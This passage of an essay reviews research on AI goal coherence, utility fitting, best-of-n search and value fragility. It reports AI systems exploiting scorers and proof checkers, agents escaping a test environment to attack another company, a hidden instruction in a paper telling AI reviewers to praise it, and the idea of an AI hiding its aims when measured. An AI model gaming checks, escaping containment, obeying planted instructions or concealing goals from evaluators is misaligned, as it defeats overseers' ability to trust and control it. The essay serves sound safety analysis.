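The group tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all current in the summer of 2025. The models answered science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also tried to repair real software (SWE-bench). For multiple-choice questions, the group used a version of the formula for probabilities, and for software, it recorded which tests each attempt passed.

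In every setting, errors were more incoherent on the questions that models took longer to answer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were clearly more incoherent. The same was true of software repairs when they counted the model's actions instead of measuring the length of its reasoning.

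As the Qwen3 models grew larger, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions and somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bias and variance both fell as these networks grew, but bias fell much faster. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

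"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In the paper's example, an AI means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The paper still raises the concern that AI could consistently pursue a badly chosen goal it was trained for, and argues that this makes research on reward hacking relatively more important.

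### Is this the coherence that matters?

One critic objected that error-incoherence has little to do with whether an AI could pursue a goal that people don't want. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent, while a model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would count as almost entirely incoherent, even though it would rarely miss by much. Another reader pointed out that the best strategy in many games is partly random. A perfect player of rock, paper, scissors makes different moves in different games, which the measure could treat as incoherence.

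The critic also thought the paper overstated its results on model size, since error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew in most of the experiments. The small networks that imitated an optimizer had a large bias because they weren't good enough at the task, so their bias is weak evidence about what a very capable system would aim for.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, apologized for a hastily written blog post about the paper and revised it to say more clearly that the measure concerns only the make-up of a model's errors. Another co-author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. But Sohl-Dickstein defended the research, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce the total error but make no comparable effort to change how much of it is random, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. In his view, people are in a much better position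 if an AI's unwanted aims vary between copies and from day to day. He also expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

Sohl-Dickstein tallied the evidence on size differently from the critic. In his count, two of the three kinds of evidence, the imitation optimizers and a survey, linked greater intelligence to less coherence, while the language models gave mixed results. In the survey, some people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organizations by intelligence, and others ranked them by coherence. The survey is weak evidence, because people may call a thermostat coherent just for having one simple aim, even though a company with thousands of aims could still pursue all of them efficiently.

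The critic had complained that the paper rules out by assumption any AI that deliberately hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such an AI would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want, which would show up as bias. That is right if the AI acts on its goal during the test. But if it behaves well whenever someone is measuring it, its only visible errors will be unintended ones, which may well be random. So the results are evidence against the idea that these models make mistakes on exams and software repairs because they have settled on a wrong goal, though few people believed that. They are much weaker evidence about goals that the tests give a model no reason to act on.

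### Does long reasoning only mark a hard question?

A second critic accepted that long reasoning and incoherent errors go together but doubted that the comparison within each question had ruled out difficulty as the cause. On many questions, a short argument can plausibly reach only one or two of the possible answers, while a longer one can reach more. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whatever model was answering it.

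Another reader thought the main result was almost inevitable. If a model's consistent errors contribute 1 unit of error on both easy and hard tasks, while its random slips contribute 1 unit on easy tasks and 9 on hard ones, its error-incoherence (the random share of its error) rises from 50 percent on easy tasks to 90 percent on hard ones. Yet the model pursues wrong goals equally on both.

One of the paper's results supports these doubts. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. If thinking for longer made models lose track of what they were doing, error-incoherence should have risen. The practical prediction still partly holds, since people will give AI harder and longer tasks whatever causes the incoherence. Averaging several attempts also reduced the variance, roughly in proportion to their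 number, but an agent can't average away actions it has already taken, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

### Choosing between a parrot and property rights

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' preferences are consistent, rather than their answers, and found that this consistency increases with scale. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes, showing each pair in both orders.

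Next, they looked for a utility function that fitted each model's choices. Because models waver, each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If x is better than y by 1 on average and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76 percent of the time. If x is better by 3, it should do so about 98 percent of the time. The researchers tested the fitted utilities on the models' choices, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models.

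Circular preferences were also rarer in larger models. The largest had them in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if a model chose between each pair by coin toss. Larger models also came closer to valuing gambles by their expected utility, and they more strongly disfavoured outcomes in which their own preferences changed a great deal, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill.

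Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a preference nobody had intended to teach it.

This is evidence that more capable models make more consistent choices, at least on this kind of question. It isn't yet evidence of a goal, because a model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would also have no circular preferences. The only test of unprompted choices used open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time.

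Some readers objected that the models had to choose even when they had no preference. A defender answered that economists use forced choices too, and that indifference shows up as an even split. But an even split could also come from a preferential gap, as with the egg and the album. Improving one option slightly would distinguish a gap from indifference.

The format is also a problem. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies models that have to state their choice in a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Their choices were coherent about the economic content, but they also depended on where an option appeared and which other options were offered. Mazeika and colleagues swapped the order of two options, which averages out a fixed preference for whichever option comes first but doesn't remove the influence of other features that shouldn't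 matter.

### Making one option better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) ran an experiment similar to the one with the egg and the extra dollar. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. If a model prefers one version to some unrelated outcome, it should also prefer every better version to that outcome.

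The researchers kept 100 of these ladders after checking them, and compared every rung with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. A ladder passed against an outcome if the model never chose a higher rung less often than a lower one. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5 percent. Yet the models could tell which rungs were better, since they picked the better of two rungs from the same ladder about 97 percent of the time when asked to compare them directly.

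The pass rate didn't clearly rise with model size. With reasoning switched off, it was 25 percent for GPT-5.4 Nano, 54 percent for the larger GPT-5.4 Mini, and 41 percent for the full GPT-5.4. Switching reasoning on raised all three rates, to 58, 74 and 59 percent, but it lowered the rate for another model, GLM-4.5, from 80 to 71 percent.

A model fails a ladder after a single small dip, even if its choices otherwise follow the rungs closely, as they usually did. But a model that always rejects all seven versions passes, because its choices never move in the wrong direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80 percent, but its choices also changed unusually little from rung to rung, so this rate doesn't show that it had the most orderly values. The average pass rate of 59.5 percent shows that a utility function can predict most of a model's choices and still get many close comparisons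 wrong, not that two fifths of models' preferences are nonsense.

Each rung is also a different sentence, so a dip could reflect the wording more than the value. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) separates the two, though for beliefs instead of preferences. Suppose a model thinks there is a 60 percent chance that a news source is careful, and that its report is 90 percent likely to be true if the source is careful and 50 percent likely if it isn't. The model should then give the report a 74 percent chance of being true. Potash asked seven recent models for all these probabilities in separate conversations, and repeated some of the questions in three wordings. An inconsistency that comes and goes with the wording is mostly noise, while one that remains under every wording is a real conflict between the model's beliefs.

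GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked equally inconsistent. GLM's inconsistencies mostly scattered around zero, so averaging repeated answers would reduce them, but much of Gemini's remained. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, and the small, fast Claude Haiku 5.5 was the least coherent. This fits the idea that coherence improves with capability, although seven models from several companies can't establish a trend. Reasoning length didn't predict coherence, even among one model's answers to different wordings of the same question.

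### A prize the model prefers

If a fitted utility function describes what a model is trying to bring about, the model should work harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities to each model's choices, much as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the utilities predicted 94 percent of the choices left out of the fitting.

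Then they had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did the same task twice, once for an outcome near the top of its ranking and once for one near the bottom. Other language models, which were not told about the prizes, then judged which text was better.

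The text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger differences in utility didn't raise the win rate, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. A plea to try hard produced the better text 77 percent of the time, so the models weren't already doing their best. They did take some account of the prizes, since they wrote worse texts when winning would fund something plainly harmful.

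A model might treat the sponsor as fictional, or treat every essay as deserving the same care, whatever depends on it. Zhou and Ackerman also didn't test the most capable models of the time. But their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the ranking is a goal the model generally tries to achieve. For the models they tested, the ranking predicts which of two outcomes they will say they prefer, but apparently not how hard they will work to bring one about.

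*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) reports more mixed results from games in which an agent's own profit conflicts with the good of the group or the environment. A model that takes too much from a shared resource may be selfish, or it may not have considered the next round. The researchers therefore estimated each agent's preferences together with its tendencies to look only one step ahead, choose imprecisely, repeat its last move and have lapses. This approach predicted new choices better than assuming perfect planning did.

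Preferences estimated from standard questionnaires and choice tasks didn't consistently predict what the agents did in the games. But a description of both their preferences and their habits of choice, fitted to one game, had some success in predicting what they did in the others. So some preferences or habits carry over between situations, and asking a model to choose between described options may be a poor way to find them.

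### Training models to decide coherently

Developers can also train for coherence directly. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, did this with six small open-weight models. In one of their problems, a college has to decide whether to offer a student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. Offering support has the lower expected cost whenever the chance of dropping out is above

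100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1 percent.

A model that puts the chance at 30 percent and recommends doing nothing contradicts itself. Before training, the models contradicted themselves similarly in a quarter to half of their decisions when they had to answer without writing out their reasoning. They also changed their probability estimates when the prompt mentioned costs, although the evidence was the same.

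The researchers trained each model on its own earlier estimates, paired with the action that those estimates and the stated costs implied. Three of the six models were trained to write out the calculation, and they then contradicted themselves in fewer than 2 percent of decisions on familiar kinds of problem. The training worked well on new subjects but less well on new ways of describing the costs. Models trained to answer directly still went wrong in 16 to 43 percent of decisions when the whole style of description was new. In a separate experiment, Yamin and colleagues trained models to decline to decide when the prompt left out one of the costs, an omission that untrained models rarely detected.

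This is evidence that developers can make a model behave more like an expected utility maximizer. But the costs came from the prompt, so this training teaches a model to apply whatever utilities it is given, without giving it a ranking of futures of its own.

Other training may do more to make a model's character stable. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) expect models to develop more coherent goals. One reason is that developers now train models to keep a stable personality and to give the same answer when only an irrelevant detail of the prompt changes. They also note that models' personalities still drift over long conversations.

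Suppose such training gave a model perfectly consistent preferences over the 10,000 plans in the earlier example, with the disastrous plan ranked first. A utility function would then predict the model's choice between any two plans.

The same model might instead have to find its own plan for a job. If it thinks of three of the 10,000 possible plans at random and carries out the one it ranks highest, that plan will be its overall favourite only 0.03 percent of the time. It would name its top-ranked option just as rarely on a test like the one with the paintings, although its preferences never conflict.

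## How search and competition add optimization after training

A model that generates only three plans will rarely produce the one it would rank highest, but its operators can request thousands of answers and use a separate program to score them and keep the best one. The whole system then selects strongly for the score, even if the model has no information about the score.

### Keeping the best of n

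The simplest way to add optimization after training is *best-of-n* selection, which draws n answers from a model, scores them and keeps the highest scorer. The model doesn't change. An answer can be selected only if it turns up in one of the n draws, so the method makes no answer more than n times as likely as it is in a single draw. Best-of-10 therefore has the same worst-case limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q at 10 percent.

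If no two answers get the same score, it is easy to work out the KL divergence from the model's ordinary behaviour. Take an answer that scores higher than a fraction u of what the model produces. It wins if it comes up in one of the n draws and the other n − 1 all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies its probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winning answers gives

log n − (n − 1)/n.

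*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the true divergence can be smaller than this but never larger. With 10,000 equally likely answers, for instance, the divergence can't exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats, however many draws the system makes.

In the example of the 10,000 plans, drawing more of them has the following effects.

| Plans drawn | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of picking the bad plan | Average true value |
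|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 8.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1% | −0.15 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | −86 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | −628 |

Even 10,000 draws miss the bad plan 37 percent of the time, because some plans come up repeatedly and others never do. Going from 100 draws to 10,000 only slightly more than doubles the divergence but makes the bad plan over 60 times as likely, so the divergence is a poor measure of the danger.

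Real models show the same pattern. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports an experiment on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, in which a reward model picked the best of N answers. As N grew, accuracy first rose and then fell. The model writing the answers stayed the same throughout, so it can't have learned to fool the reward model, and picking from more answers was enough to lower accuracy. When the researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers, accuracy kept improving as N grew.

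Selection can also undo a limit that developers imposed in training. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-n sampling in which the number of samples is random. Without further training, it comes very close to the behaviour that training with a KL penalty aims for. So if a developer stops training early as a precaution, whoever deploys the model can add the missing optimization afterwards.

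Commenters on Turner's work disagreed about whether drawing an answer from a model is a mild form of search. One imagined using GPT-3 to write a 600-token essay in praise of a company. Asking the model for the essay would usually produce something reasonable, but searching all possible essays for the one with the highest score would probably turn up the word "good" repeated 600 times. Best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one that scores highest, lies between the two. With few draws, the result still looks like something the model would write, but with enough draws it depends only on the scorer.

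### Searching with a scorer

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that looks for algorithms and mathematical constructions, repeatedly revises programs rather than just picking from a list of answers. A language model rewrites parts of some of the best programs found so far. A scoring program, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new version, and the high scorers become the material for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the system on 67 problems.

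In the mode the group mostly used, each program runs its own search. It has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best construction it can. One slow call to the language model can therefore lead to millions of quick, scored attempts.

Search can partly make up for a weaker model. On one problem in analysis, the cheapest way to beat the best published bound was to run an inexpensive language model many times, for a few dollars in total. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as a more expensive one. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions.

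AlphaEvolve matched the best known results on most of the problems and improved on several. It also exploited its scorers, which Georgiev and colleagues call a "cheating phenomenon". Some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a scorer can check only a finite number of points, and the function can dip below zero between them. The language model needn't have understood this loophole, because the search would keep any rewrite that happened to exploit it and scored well as a result.

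Others who used the system had similar trouble. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes apparently perfect scores that came from weak tests or a scoring defect. It adds that a result's meaning depends on the test set, penalties, tie-breaking rules and stopping rule. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) therefore makes the mathematician responsible for designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

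A good search may need a score that differs from the goal. In one problem, Georgiev and colleagues wanted to arrange cylinders so that they all touched each other. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of touching cylinders, because small improvements raised it. A count would have scored near misses no higher than attempts that were far off. Users can apply the exact test at the end, but the search optimizes the distance-based score.

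AlphaEvolve comes close to satisfying all four assumptions behind the classic picture of a maximizer. It searches very widely, scores candidates with a single evaluator that stays fixed during a run, and keeps the best one it finds. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) expresses the aim of such systems as an argmax over programs, and notes that they work only in fields that have an evaluator. In these experiments, a loophole could at worst produce a worthless piece of mathematics. If the same loop chose plans for a company's agents, it could do much more harm, even if nothing inside the loop had a goal.

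### Why a proof checker withstands search

More search is harmful only if the evaluator scores some bad options too highly. If it had scored all 10,000 plans correctly, drawing all of them would have found the best one. Nobody can build such an evaluator for plans in general, but evaluators for mathematical proofs come close. People and AI systems can write proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks each step.

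Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, explain why some claims are much easier to check than others. One valid proof settles the claim that a theorem has a proof. But the claim that a computer system has no exploitable flaw covers every possible attack, so no list of failed attacks can settle it. A test suite has the same weakness, because a working program must handle every input and the tests cover only some of them.

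They contrast two events in which a model proposed candidates and a program checked them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents on hacking tasks in an isolated environment that it had tested. The agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs checked in Lean. The agents' escape showed that passing the earlier tests hadn't made the environment secure, whereas each checked proof established its theorem.

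Kang and Kim also prove that a correct checker accepts only valid candidates, whether they come from a capable model or a random list. A better proposer only finds valid candidates sooner. If the search stops without finding a proof, one may still exist, and Kang and Kim show that on undecidable problems the search will wrongly stop infinitely often.

The October release shows the difference a checker makes. OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. About 42 percent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

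The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* explains that a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof or correct a statement. A proof checker would reject an argument that depends on a wrong sign. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, and was mainly concerned about those without a Lean proof.

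Selection makes results without such a check riskier than they look. If the model had written a wrong proof for each of the roughly 3,600 problems missing from the release, a reviewer who spots 99 percent of wrong proofs would still have let about 36 through, which is a lot compared with a few hundred genuine results. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve, which would help outsiders judge how much selection there was.

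### Fooling the checker

Like other software, Lean has flaws, and AI has become good at finding them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had passed only because of a bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. According to Lean's release notes (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 to find a way to make the kernel accept a false theorem. The recommended procedure for checking proofs from untrusted sources was unaffected.

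In September, Lean's developers fixed three more flaws of this kind, which an OpenAI researcher had found using the company's internal models. Ordinary code could not trigger any of them, because each required an input built for the purpose. One also required a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Independent checkers help, since a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another, but one such checker, nanoda, also accepted one of the three bogus proofs.

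Two specialists have bet $256 on whether such defences will hold. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that within a year an AI-written proof with a hidden flaw will pass the recommended check and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention. Max expects this because companies have strong incentives to train models on Lean, and reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. Thomas, who works on Lean, also expects models to cheat and more bugs to appear. But the recommended procedure passes only an inert file from the untrusted program to the checker, and experts can then examine that file in many ways. Thomas thinks that if a hack gets past one of these methods, another will usually catch it.

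Both worry about what training would do if the checker had an undiscovered flaw. A model rewarded for defeating Lean and the systems monitoring it might also have learned to deceive people.

A checker can also work perfectly and still verify the wrong claim. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a library of Lean proofs about machine learning, calls this the most dangerous failure its developers encountered. AI had mistranslated three statements into Lean, and several rounds of AI review had missed the mistakes. The agent kept trying to prove them and restructuring the work until a person found counterexamples. The developers recommend that people check every statement before the AI tries to prove it.

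OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, had a milder mismatch. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI suggested that its models might have found two different proofs.

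When what has to be proved is stated clearly, though, checking scales well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with Claude takes about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean's developers confirmed it the day after the announcement. No one could read that much code, but people can check that the theorem at the end is the one they wanted. We have no comparable statement of what makes a future good, so a search for good futures has to rely on evaluators much closer to the reward model than to Lean.

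### Would a maximizer win?

If strong search is risky, developers could agree to use less of it, but Wei Dai objects that somebody else won't. As with soft optimization, Dai expects an AI that maximizes to beat an equally well-resourced one that doesn't. Developers who gave up maximizing would then lose control of the future to those who hadn't.

Turner thinks a wiser AI would rule out large parts of the space of possible plans in advance, and decide what to think about next and for how long, rather than compare every plan. An AI that compares every plan has to consider the most manipulative and frightening ideas that exist and make sure it overrates none of them, so it would spend part of its effort protecting its judgement from its own search.

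Dai answered that the wiser agent still picks the best plan it hasn't ruled out, and might find one that fools it. Turner rejected this description, saying that he usually considers at most three plans and that his choice depends mostly on the habits of thought that suggest them.

Turner is right about an AI that literally searches everything, since no competitor would have the resources to run one. But the argument only requires a rival that searches somewhat more than is wise, and such a rival may do well for a long time.

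Suppose two firms each make 50 decisions, and for each decision they face a fresh list of 10,000 plans like the one in the example. The cautious firm takes the best of 10 plans and the reckless firm takes the best of 100. If neither hits a disaster, the cautious firm averages 9.1 points per decision and the reckless firm averages 9.9. The chance of at least one disaster is 5 percent for the cautious firm and 39 percent for the reckless one. So about three times in five, the reckless firm gets through all 50 decisions unharmed, with better results than the cautious firm.

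Over enough decisions the cautious firm does far better, but investors and customers may choose between the two before then. If the public bears the loss of 1,000 instead of the firm, the reckless firm may survive even a disaster.

Competition will drive only so much search, because going from 100 plans to 1,000 takes ten times as much computing power and improves the good plans by less than a tenth of a point. Extra search is still worthwhile when a rare find would be very valuable, as with the proof of a famous conjecture. OpenAI says each result in its October release took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's reasoning, which is little for an open problem. A proof checker makes that kind of search fairly safe, but most valuable rare finds, such as new drugs or business strategies, have no such checker.

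### What customers can see

Customers could make reckless optimization unprofitable by refusing to buy systems that chase scores, but whether they do depends on what they notice. A customer who has as good an experience with GPT-5.6 Sol as nostalgebraist did has no reason to switch, no matter how often the model cheats in METR's tests.

Score-chasing can also work by manipulating judges without their knowledge. Nick Brown, who hunts for misconduct in research papers, found one with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to give it a good review. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters the same colour as the graph. Retraction Watch reports that the journal's publisher retracted the paper only after Brown spotted the text.

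Buyers also act as graders, and they can become harder to fool. Dai pointed out that charitable funders judge many proposals, some written to exploit them. People don't conclude from this that grant-making is hopeless. Funders know the danger and tighten their procedures. Turner agreed that this makes sense in a world that already contains people who want status and power, but thought it would be foolish to build new systems that aim to win over the funders.

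Some investors are funding evaluators that are harder to game. Max and Thomas report that methods for proving software correct, which only a few academics worked on for a long time, are suddenly attracting tens to hundreds of millions of dollars in venture capital. AI companies advertise Lean checks as evidence that their results are sound, which suggests that people care whether a high score is real.

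Even a real success may not give the audience what it wanted. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of OpenAI's October manuscripts AI garbage, and would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. The Association for Human Mathematics asked mathematicians to stop working with the company. But Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era, and Hector Pasten found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before, as Infobae reports. Either way, the number of solved problems had gone up, and OpenAI had reason to publicize the increase.

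All of this is anecdotal, but it suggests that customers punish score-chasing when the damage shows up before they choose again. They will probably reward it when they see the score first and the damage comes later or falls on somebody else.

### Scores that change

People change the scores that real systems optimize. AlphaEvolve's users fix a scorer when they find a loophole, and Lean's developers fixed the kernel several times in 2026. A company may also retrain its reward model or switch to a different measure of success.

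Corrections help less when more searching happens between them. An AlphaEvolve scorer stays the same for a whole run, and a single program in that run can try millions of constructions in under two minutes. Each correction can also introduce new errors. If the developers corrected the score of the one bad plan but accidentally overrated another by as much, the next search would be just as dangerous as the last.

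A person who reviews the winning plan acts as a second evaluator, which helps if their errors differ from the first evaluator's. If the reviewer catches the bad plan nine times out of ten, the chance of carrying it out under best-of-10,000 selection falls from 63 percent to about 6 percent.

That figure assumes that the system stops after a rejection. If it runs again after each rejection until the reviewer approves something, the chance of ending up with the bad plan rises to about 15 percent. Good plans come up less often than the bad one, so the reviewer sees the bad plan repeatedly and has more chances to approve it by mistake. Using AI as the reviewer may make this worse, since repeated AI review failed to catch the three mistranslated statements in *AI4SLT*.

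## What remains of the fragility worry if AI does not fully maximize

Joe Carlsmith separates three questions that people tend to conflate when discussing fragility: how good the future would be after an AI took over, whether an AI would want to take over if that were easy, and whether it would want to if that were hard. Dropping the assumption that AI fully maximizes affects each answer differently.

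How much of the fragility worry remains depends partly on how far the AI's values are from ours. If an AI's goal is to make paperclips, even mild optimization leaves little that people value, just as people who pursue human values in a relaxed way make few paperclips. Carlsmith thinks extreme optimization matters more when the values are close. Suppose one AI is helpful, harmless and honest, and another has slightly odd versions of those concepts. The two will mostly act alike, and it may take a strong search to find the cases where they act differently.

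### What taking the limit adds

Cross and colleagues define extreme optimization exactly. Their *optimizer* is a rule that takes a value function g, a starting probability for each state of the world, and a level of power k, and returns new probabilities. At k = 0 the probabilities stay the same. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and in the limit all the probability collects on states where g is at or near its maximum. One example, which results from a KL penalty with k in place of 1/β, makes each state's probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(kg).

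A value function is *η-catastrophic* if, for every optimizer and every starting distribution, expected human value ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. It is *catastrophic* if η is the lowest human value available.

In the finite model with the railway switches, a strict enough test could rule out every catastrophic function, but this is no longer true when the world varies continuously. Here a state is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms, and both value functions are continuous and run from 0 to 1. Developers check that the probability of the AI's function differing from the human one by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic function passes this test. The proof again gives the worst state the top score, this time with a few smaller changes and a spike thin enough to pass the test.

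But the spike decides the outcome only because k grows without limit. Since g lies between 0 and 1, the KL rule can't make any group of states more than eᵏ times as likely as it was at the start. Suppose ordinary states have values spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the AI scores them correctly. Suppose also that a bad state is worth 0 but scores 1, and starts with a probability of one in a million.

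| Power k | Chance of the bad state | Average human value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1 in 41,000 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.7% | 0.87 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.30 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

An AI that stayed at k = 50 would do people a lot of good, although its value function is catastrophic by the definition. But making the bad state rarer gives only limited protection. The bad state becomes as likely as all the others combined at a k of about 94, and making it a thousand times rarer raises that only to about 158. So the theorem is a reason to worry about an AI whose power keeps growing while its values stay the same. The definition also covers argmax, which picks the top state at any power above zero and so reaches the disaster without k having to grow.

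Another of their theorems concerns an AI that values everything people value, but in the wrong proportions. Human value depends on a list of attributes, and both people and the AI prefer more of each. The AI will therefore end up on the frontier, where no attribute can improve without another getting worse. If the attributes are bounded, an η-catastrophic function of this kind exists exactly when people value some point on the frontier at η or less. In one example, a restaurant's AI values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

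In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the best balance was worth 6.64 and ignoring beauty gave 4.25, which is also the lowest value anywhere on that frontier. An AI that values both but weighs them badly can therefore do as much damage as one that ignores beauty, but no more. Total loss requires an unusual set of possibilities, one that includes a state that is better than each other state in one respect and worse in another. Cross and colleagues consider this possible but not very natural.

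A limit on the AI's largest error would prevent a disaster. If the AI's score for every state is within 0.05 of the human score, the state it rates highest is at most 0.1 worse than the best state, however powerful the AI is. Winter Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, because a change to the AI's scores in one tiny region is enough to break it.

### Does a near miss give a near-miss future?

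Katja Grace questions whether realistic errors about human values look like spikes. In the usual examples, somebody writes down human values and forgets an item such as consciousness. Grace compares this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system also learns faces imperfectly, but the faces it produces usually look like faces. She guesses that learned values would be much closer to ours than written ones, in the sense that pursuing them would not destroy everything.

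John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that "close" has no fixed meaning here. Two sets of values might seem almost identical to a person but be far apart in the terms an AI uses, or the reverse. He expected vision systems with richer data to learn roughly our concept of a tree, but didn't expect the same for values. He also said we had no way to check whether an AI's concepts matched ours. Rohin Shah was more hopeful about what AI would learn, but agreed that freezing a learned version of human values and then making the AI more capable was reasonably likely to go badly.

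Recognizing faces is also easier than finding the most face-like thing possible. When researchers adjust an image to make part of a vision network respond as strongly as possible, they tend to get noise and strange patterns. But Carlsmith points out that a current AI asked for the most cat-like picture draws a cat. He isn't sure which is the better test. For an AI that makes plans, that probably depends on whether it simply writes a plan or keeps revising it to raise the plan's score.

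Turner similarly regards fragility as a measure of how much the outcome changes when an agent's values change slightly. This depends on how the agent acts on those values. The same flawed value function could be disastrous in a maximizer and tolerable in a quantilizer, so Grace and Yudkowsky may both be right, but about different kinds of agent.

Grace also argues that people can correct mistakes if AI gains influence gradually. Companies and political processes already serve aims that differ from what most people want, but laws and social pressure keep them roughly in line. The outcome depends on whether AI gains influence faster than people can correct it. Even if its values eventually became permanent, she thinks they might by then be good enough to produce a wonderful world, though not the best one imaginable.

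This seems plausible for an AI whose errors show up early. It seems less plausible for an AI that hides its aims because, as one reader objected, training would no longer keep those aims close to what people want. Wei Dai worried that advanced AI might be humanity's last good opportunity to get its values right, so any remaining error would be permanent.

Yudkowsky no longer puts much weight on near misses. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), quotes him as saying that with current technology we're "not likely to get that kind of close miss". Yudkowsky now expects an AI to get parts of its goal roughly right on its training examples, but he expects the outcomes that best satisfy the goal outside training to be nothing like what people hoped for. If he is right, Grace's argument won't protect us. But the pessimistic case then depends less on a general fact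 about value and more on a prediction about training, which experiments can at least partly test. The pessimistic case also still assumes that the AI will search for the maximum.

### When would an AI want to take over?

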